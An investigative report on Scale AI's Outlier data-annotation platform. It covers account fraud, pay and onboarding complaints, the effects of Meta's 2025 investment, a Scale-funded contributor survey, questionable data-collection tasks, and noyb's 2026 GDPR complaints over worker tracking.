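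A former contributor told Inc. that the work often called for advanced degrees that many people did not have. A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, said customers asked for people with certain degrees but "there were no verification checks". The manager recalled a time when the team that assigned contributors sent over 800 spammers at once. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid because there were too many to catch, and that some whom Scale removed came back by using a VPN to hide their location.

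To counter spam, Scale advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text written by ChatGPT. Memos and guidelines also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Remotasks left Kenya and Pakistan in March 2024, near the end of this period, so spam may have been part of what Scale meant by "enhanced security protocols".

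A Scale spokesperson said Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before anything reached customers. Those safeguards, if they worked, would have affected what Google received, but the former workers were mainly describing who got onto the project. The case is weaker evidence about Outlier than about Scale as a whole, because the project drew on people from both platforms, it began before Outlier's likely launch, and the queue manager worked for Remotasks.

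It is also unclear how much the checks on degrees improved. By 2026 Outlier was asking applicants for a CV and a LinkedIn profile, both of which applicants write themselves. A good skill test could make up for weak checks, since someone who can solve hard chemistry problems is useful even without a degree, but only if the person who passes the test also does the tasks.

### Accounts for sale

According to people who sold Outlier accounts, the person using an account was often not the person who had registered it. Scale paid much more in rich countries, so an account from one of them was valuable to a worker elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch investigated this trade by joining a WhatsApp group called "Remotask Accounts", which had about 1,000 members. One of its reporters posed as a Spanish resident called Bartolome and met "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted to open an account in Bartolome's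 name.

Felix began the application through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a private home. Such proxies are harder to spot than an ordinary VPN, whose addresses are well known. Outlier texted Bartolome's Spanish phone and then asked for his photo ID, and the reporter stopped there. The identity check worked as designed, but a real Bartolome could have uploaded his own ID and handed the account to Felix.

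The reporters then advertised for people to work on an account for 40% of its earnings. At $35 an hour, a rate one seller quoted, the worker would get $14 and the account's owner $21. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer. One, Jonathan, said he had been working on an Italian account and sent images with dates, project names and the address of his proxy. Another, Mugo, said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts and that he could not work out why.

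Some of these claims deserve little trust. Felix boasted of getting ten false accounts ready for work each day, and the seller who quoted $35 took $100 from Bartolome, demanded more and never delivered an account. Jonathan's images are better evidence that people were using borrowed accounts, but they don't show how many. A stand-in could be competent. Jonathan's field was mathematical problem-solving, and he may have been better at it than the account's owner, but the customer could not tell who was giving the answers.

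Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor had to pass identity verification before getting work, and that it also monitored behaviour for signs of fraud. The American student in Germany had noticed it banning "significantly more people". Stricter checks also block more honest contributors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to impostors. A lenient check catches 70 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the 900 honest contributors, or 9 people. A stricter check that catches 90 but wrongly blocks 8%, or 72 people, would remove 20 more impostors and lock out 63 more honest contributors.

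TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reported that some of the files Scale had left open to the public labelled workers as cheating, and others listed people it had banned in error. Scale had a reason to err on the strict side, because spam could lose it a customer, whereas a wrongful ban mostly hurt the contributor. More intrusive identity checks might reduce both missed spammers and wrongful bans, but they later led to privacy complaints in Europe. Scale knew of the problem by late 2024, when Fast Company Middle East described it as trying to stop fraud "without locking out legitimate users".

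### What Scale changed

In her November 2024 announcement, Zhu promised that contributors would see their pay rate while working on a task and a detailed breakdown in an earnings tab. Scale was also offering backup projects for when the main one ran out. Zhu wrote that the support team now resolved 90% of questions about pay within three days. She gave no earlier figure for comparison, and a question could count as resolved even if Scale refused to pay.

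In April 2025 Scale AI gave more contributors access to a marketplace where they could choose between projects, and let them start skill screenings themselves to qualify for new work. It had quadrupled the support team and added a chatbot that passed harder cases to a human. A pilot scheme let contributors ask for more explanation of the feedback on their tasks. Members of Oracle, a loyalty programme for top contributors, would get extra earning opportunities and priority support.

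These measures address several of the complaints. A visible rate lets people see a pay cut before they do hours of work, and contributors who can choose between projects can avoid those with impossible time limits. But Scale did not promise to pay for all onboarding, and a marketplace cannot help much when there are too few tasks. Giving Oracle members priority may also make newer contributors wait longer for help with a suspended account.

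There is little independent evidence of the effect. John joined a month after Zhu's announcement and still had unpaid training and long gaps between tasks. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, based on internal messages and interviews with five current and former workers, reported that contractors were still complaining of lengthy unpaid onboarding later in 2025. In April 2026, one Glassdoor reviewer reported never having had a problem with pay, while another found it difficult to get onto projects. Payment may have become more reliable while work remained scarce, but two reviews are weak evidence for this.

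## Outlier after Meta's investment, June 2025 to December 2026

In June 2025 Meta, already one of Scale's customers, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired Wang for a new unit working on more powerful AI. Jason Droege became Scale's interim chief executive. Scale still held confidential work for Meta's rivals. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to leave too.

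### Why OpenAI left

OpenAI did not blame the deal for its decision to phase out its work with Scale. A spokesperson said OpenAI had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, according to Metz (2025) in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*. It wanted more specialised data for the models it was now building to imitate human reasoning and for agents that work with little input from users. Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. A person familiar with the matter said OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which finds experts for AI developers.

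Scale had created Outlier to supply exactly this kind of expertise, so the explanation is damaging if true. Forbes had also reported that OpenAI had been winding down the work for months, and the leaked documents about Bulba Experts show that Scale had trouble finding qualified people. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said right after the deal that the company intended to keep working with Scale, and OpenAI had little reason to talk publicly about its fear of a competitor. Both motives probably played a part.

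### Thinner work and a record quarter

Perrigo (2025), in *Meta's $15 Billion Scale Deal Could Leave Gig Workers Behind*, wrote that Scale's gig workers were unlikely to benefit from Meta's money. A month after the deal, Scale laid off about 200 employees (14% of its staff) and 500 contractors. Jackson (2025), in *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, reported that Droege cited changes in demand. GovTech's *Bay Area AI Company Cuts Staffing Following $14.3B Meta Investment* reported that Scale still planned to hire later that year in the units that serve businesses and governments.

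Scale later closed a team in its Dallas office of more than a dozen contractors who did generalist tasks, such as improving chatbots' writing. Scale attributed the closure to an industry shift towards technical, expert-level work, according to telecomlive.in's *ScaleAl, in which Mark Zuckerberg invested $14.3 billion, lays off entire team*, a summary of a Business Insider report. The contractors worked on site and were not ordinary Outlier contributors, but many people on Outlier did similar tasks.

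About five months after the deal, contractors told Business Insider that Scale had cut their pay and that they had less work, in addition to the unpaid onboarding. More of them were leaving, and activity in Outlier's main internal chatroom had fallen markedly. The fall in chatroom activity is weaker evidence of departures, since people can stop posting and keep working.

Scale denied that its business was shrinking and said the current quarter was on track to be its biggest, according to Business Insider's *Dealmaking in the AI age is tricky*. Droege had said in September, in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025), that the company had grown every month since the deal. He put revenue from its newer applications business at $200 million to $300 million and called the data business "very, very large".

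Scale and the contractors could both be right. Suppose, with invented figures, that Scale earns $150 million a quarter from data and $50 million from applications. If data falls to $140 million while applications rise to $75 million, total revenue grows from $200 million to $215 million, but contributors have less work. Data revenue could also rise while generalists lose tasks, if customers pay more for a smaller number of specialists.

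### The survey that Scale paid for

In October 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics surveyed Outlier contributors for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry*, published that December. Scale funded the study, and Oxford Economics consulted the company when preparing the questions. The researchers emailed a random selection of contributors in the United States. After removing contradictory, careless and incomplete responses, they had 914 to analyse.

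Of these people, 84% held at least a bachelor's degree, double the share in the US workforce. The highest qualification was a master's or professional degree for 32% and a doctorate for 9%. For a sample of 914, the 95% margin of error on the 84% is about 2.4 percentage points either way. A bigger risk is that the people who replied differed from those who did not, and Oxford Economics gave no response rate. Still, the result is close to the 79% that Scale had reported for its US contributors in 2024, so there is little reason to doubt that most of them were graduates.

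It is less clear whether they used their degrees. When asked where they had contributed most, 21% chose language, 18% creative writing, 13% generalist projects, 5% mathematics and 4% coding. Only 39% counted subject expertise among the most important skills for the work, while 94% chose attention to detail and 88% the ability to follow complex instructions. Much of the work therefore seems to have needed careful, literate people more than specialists. Contributors without specialist skills also had the most to lose if customers moved to expert-level work.

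Income had drawn 94% of respondents to Outlier, and flexibility had drawn 91%. Most (87%) used their earnings to cover living costs or other regular bills. Oxford Economics also reported that 94% had other "professional and academic activities", but that includes full-time carers, retired people and freelancers looking for a job. Only about half had a full-time or part-time job or ran their own business.

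The study has no figures for what contributors earned, so it doesn't show whether they were well paid. More than half said they worked fewer than 20 hours a week, including onboarding and research. With earnings for the same people, the researchers could have estimated their real hourly pay, counting unpaid time.

The survey may also have missed people who had left. Oxford Economics did not say whether its mailing list included them, and those who left in frustration would be less likely to answer an email from the platform. Their answers could change the results a great deal. For example, 64% of respondents agreed that the work offered good opportunities for progression. If one person had left for every person who stayed, and only 20% of the leavers agreed, the figure for the whole group would be (64 + 20) / 2 = 42%. The 20% is invented, but a survey of current contributors cannot rule it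 out.

### Tasks that needed no degree

In April 2026, The Guardian published *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, for which Aisha Down interviewed 10 people who had worked for Outlier in Britain, the United States and Australia. Many also worked as journalists, teachers or librarians, or were graduate students. Outlier had invited them to "become the expert that AI learns from", but some of their tasks had little to do with expertise.

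Seven contributors described searching other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts for material and tagging people with their names, locations and friends. Some of the accounts belonged to people under 18. Each submission had to contain data that other contributors had not yet uploaded, so they had to keep finding new people. One contributor tried to use only photos of celebrities and public figures. Another task told contributors to collect only artwork made by humans. When they ran out of other sources, they turned to artists' social media accounts.

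Several people also had to transcribe audio from pornography or label photos of dead animals and dog faeces. A doctoral student received pornographic audio after Outlier promised that the project would contain no nudity or gore.

A source at Scale told the newspaper that contributors did not look at private accounts but did use children's public social media data. The source said Scale did not take on pornography projects or ask for copyrighted art, and that it shut down tasks when someone flagged inappropriate content. The source was unaware of any task that involved labelling people's ages, but the newspaper's reporter saw a task in which contributors had to put a person's Facebook photos in order of age.

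The Guardian wrote that "tens of thousands" of people had been paid for this kind of work. Ten interviews are too few to establish that number, but the screenshots and videos the newspaper saw confirm that some of these tasks existed. Labelling family photos might help a model recognise faces as people age, but a physicist would do it no better than anyone else. Most of the contributors were still taking tasks, and one said that many people "really needed this job".

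They also had to do repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI to qualify for some projects. On the complaint that pay fell below the advertised rates, the source said rates changed after recruitment only when workers chose lower-paid projects. Workers whose well-paid project has just ended may feel that this choice is like a pay cut.

### The 2026 offer and the 900,000 experts

By August 2026 Outlier typically required at least "undergraduate-level expertise" and preferred graduate students and people with a master's degree or doctorate, though it encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether they met every requirement. Its homepage showed five jobs, four for experts in cardiology, dermatology, mathematics and personal finance and one evaluating spoken conversations in English. All five paid "up to $50" an hour. Scale had offered PhDs a flat $50 in an advert from around spring 2023,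 so its move towards experts had not raised the top advertised rate. The homepage gave no lower limit, so the advertised rate is little guide to what a typical contributor earned.

Besides ranking answers, contributors now wrote difficult questions and grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. For the question about hydrochloric acid, a chemist might award one point for counting the hydrogen ions from water, one for a pH of about 6.98, and one for explaining why the solution cannot be alkaline. An answer that gives a pH of 8 would probably score zero. A developer can use the rubric to mark thousands of later answers without asking the chemist again. This reuse makes an expert's hour more valuable and may leave generalists with fewer answers to rank.

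Scale also runs the Human Frontier Collective, a separate programme for specialists with its own platform. The platform's privacy policy took effect on September 24, 2025, and covers Smart Ecosystem, as Outlier's does. This gave Scale a second place to send demanding work, though it is unclear how much it sent there.

On its website, Outlier claims to have more than 900,000 "verified experts" in 52 countries and to have paid out over $600 million. That averages about $670 a person, or around 13 hours' pay at $50 an hour and 44 hours' pay at $15, spread over more than three years. Elsewhere on the homepage, the company claims to have helped "over 9,000,000 experts". That figure is probably a typing error, but it would lower the average to $67.

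An average like this can mislead, because three groups are easy to confuse:

- **Registered:** people who have opened an account and perhaps passed an identity check.
- **Paid:** people who have earned money at least once.
- **Active:** people who have worked recently.

Outlier does not define "verified", but the identity check comes before any paid task, so a person could pass it and never earn anything. If, for illustration, only 100,000 of the 900,000 had ever been paid, the average among them would be $6,000. Other evidence also suggests that far fewer than 900,000 people were working. In November 2024 Zhu said that tens of thousands had earned money in the past year. Oxford Economics estimated that about 200,000 people earned money from the whole American industry in 2024. Glenn Danas, a lawyer representing workers in lawsuits against Scale and similar companies, told The Guardian that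 hundreds of thousands of people worldwide worked for such platforms altogether.

The homepage also describes the 900,000 as "MAs, PhDs, and college graduates", but in Scale's own survey, 7% of US contributors had only a high school diploma. Outlier's list of customers, on another page, may also be out of date. It names OpenAI first among the companies its contributors train AI for, but OpenAI told the Guardian that it had stopped working with Scale in June 2025.

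### The European privacy complaints

On October 27, 2026, noyb made five complaints against Scale public in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). noyb is a non-profit in Vienna that brings cases under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It worked with the French association Intérêt à Agir, the security researchers Reversing.Works, and DiPLab, a research group that studies platform work.

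*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that each complaint concerns one Outlier worker. noyb filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. A company with a main office in the EU usually deals with a single lead regulator, but Scale has no such office. Outlier's July 2024 privacy policy listed only a representative in Dublin for people to contact.

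#### Trackers and session recording

The first grievance is about trackers, pieces of code that make a worker's browser contact other companies while a page is open. The browser can send those companies an internet address, a device identifier and details of the page. noyb says companies such as TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook received information this way. "Why should LinkedIn or Facebook know which tasks you're working on?" asked Lisa Steinfeld Leiser, a lawyer at noyb.

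The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's internet traffic on May 22, 2026. The recording shows connections to LinkedIn, Google and several analytics services, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The complaints describe up to 19 trackers. In the French complaint, noyb alleges that one of the analytics services, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and typing and sent data every few seconds. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying an entire work session, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), a summary of Reuters' reporting. This kind of software can reconstruct the screen from a log of the page and of each timed movement, without filming it.

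DiPLab examined browser traffic from 11 workers, interviewed about 35 people in 13 European countries and read 94 instruction manuals. These figures come from a summary written by ChatGPT, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), and need checking against DiPLab's own report. Eleven workers would be too few to estimate average pay, but they are more informative about trackers because a website usually loads much the same code for everyone. The traffic shows which companies a browser contacted, but not whether the worker had accepted tracking in a cookie notice or what those companies did with the data.

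#### Face checks and unanswered requests

The second grievance is about Persona, a company that checks contributors' identities using official documents and video of their faces. noyb says Outlier repeated these checks without explaining why. According to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026), Outlier acknowledged in its March 2026 privacy policy that it might collect measurements of people's faces and keep verification data for up to two years after their last contact with the platform.

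Scale has a reason to repeat the checks, since a later one could catch someone using a bought account. But the GDPR gives special protection to biometric data used to identify people, so regulators will have to consider whether Scale had a valid legal basis and whether a less intrusive check would have worked.

The third grievance concerns four contributors who asked Scale for a copy of their personal data and, according to noyb, never got an answer. It should be the easiest to test, because dated messages would show whether Scale met the GDPR's deadline, which is normally one month, or up to three for complicated requests. The requested data could help a suspended contributor find out why the platform had blocked them.

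#### Scale's reply

Scale rejected the allegations on October 28 as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it disclosed its practices and required contributors' consent to them. It said its tools verified identities, prevented fraud, protected customers' confidential information and made sure payments were accurate. Scale also said it did not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

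These purposes could justify identity checks and some recording of work, but they do not explain why TikTok or Facebook would need data from a page where someone is working. Outlier had disclosed in its July 2024 policy that it shared personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing, but disclosing the tracking did not amount to getting people's consent.

Scale's reliance on consent also conflicts with its own rules for a separate screen-monitoring tool. As Popular AI explains, the tool takes a screenshot about once a minute on some projects and sometimes records video. It can capture private notifications and other browser tabs. Contributors switch it on themselves, but in a notice dated August 19, 2026, Scale wrote that it did not rely on GDPR consent for this monitoring and claimed a "legitimate interest" instead. That legal basis requires a company to weigh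 its needs against people's rights.

Contributors may refuse the tool and stay on Outlier, but they cannot do paid work on projects that require it. Under the same notice, an automated detection can lead to a suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases after a single picture. Scale deletes ordinary pictures after seven days and video after 90 days, with exceptions such as investigations. The disputed trackers are a different system.

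noyb wants the regulators to investigate, fine Scale and examine how Outlier assigns tasks. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. As of November 3, 2026, no regulator had found that Scale broke the law, and noyb had given no date for a decision.
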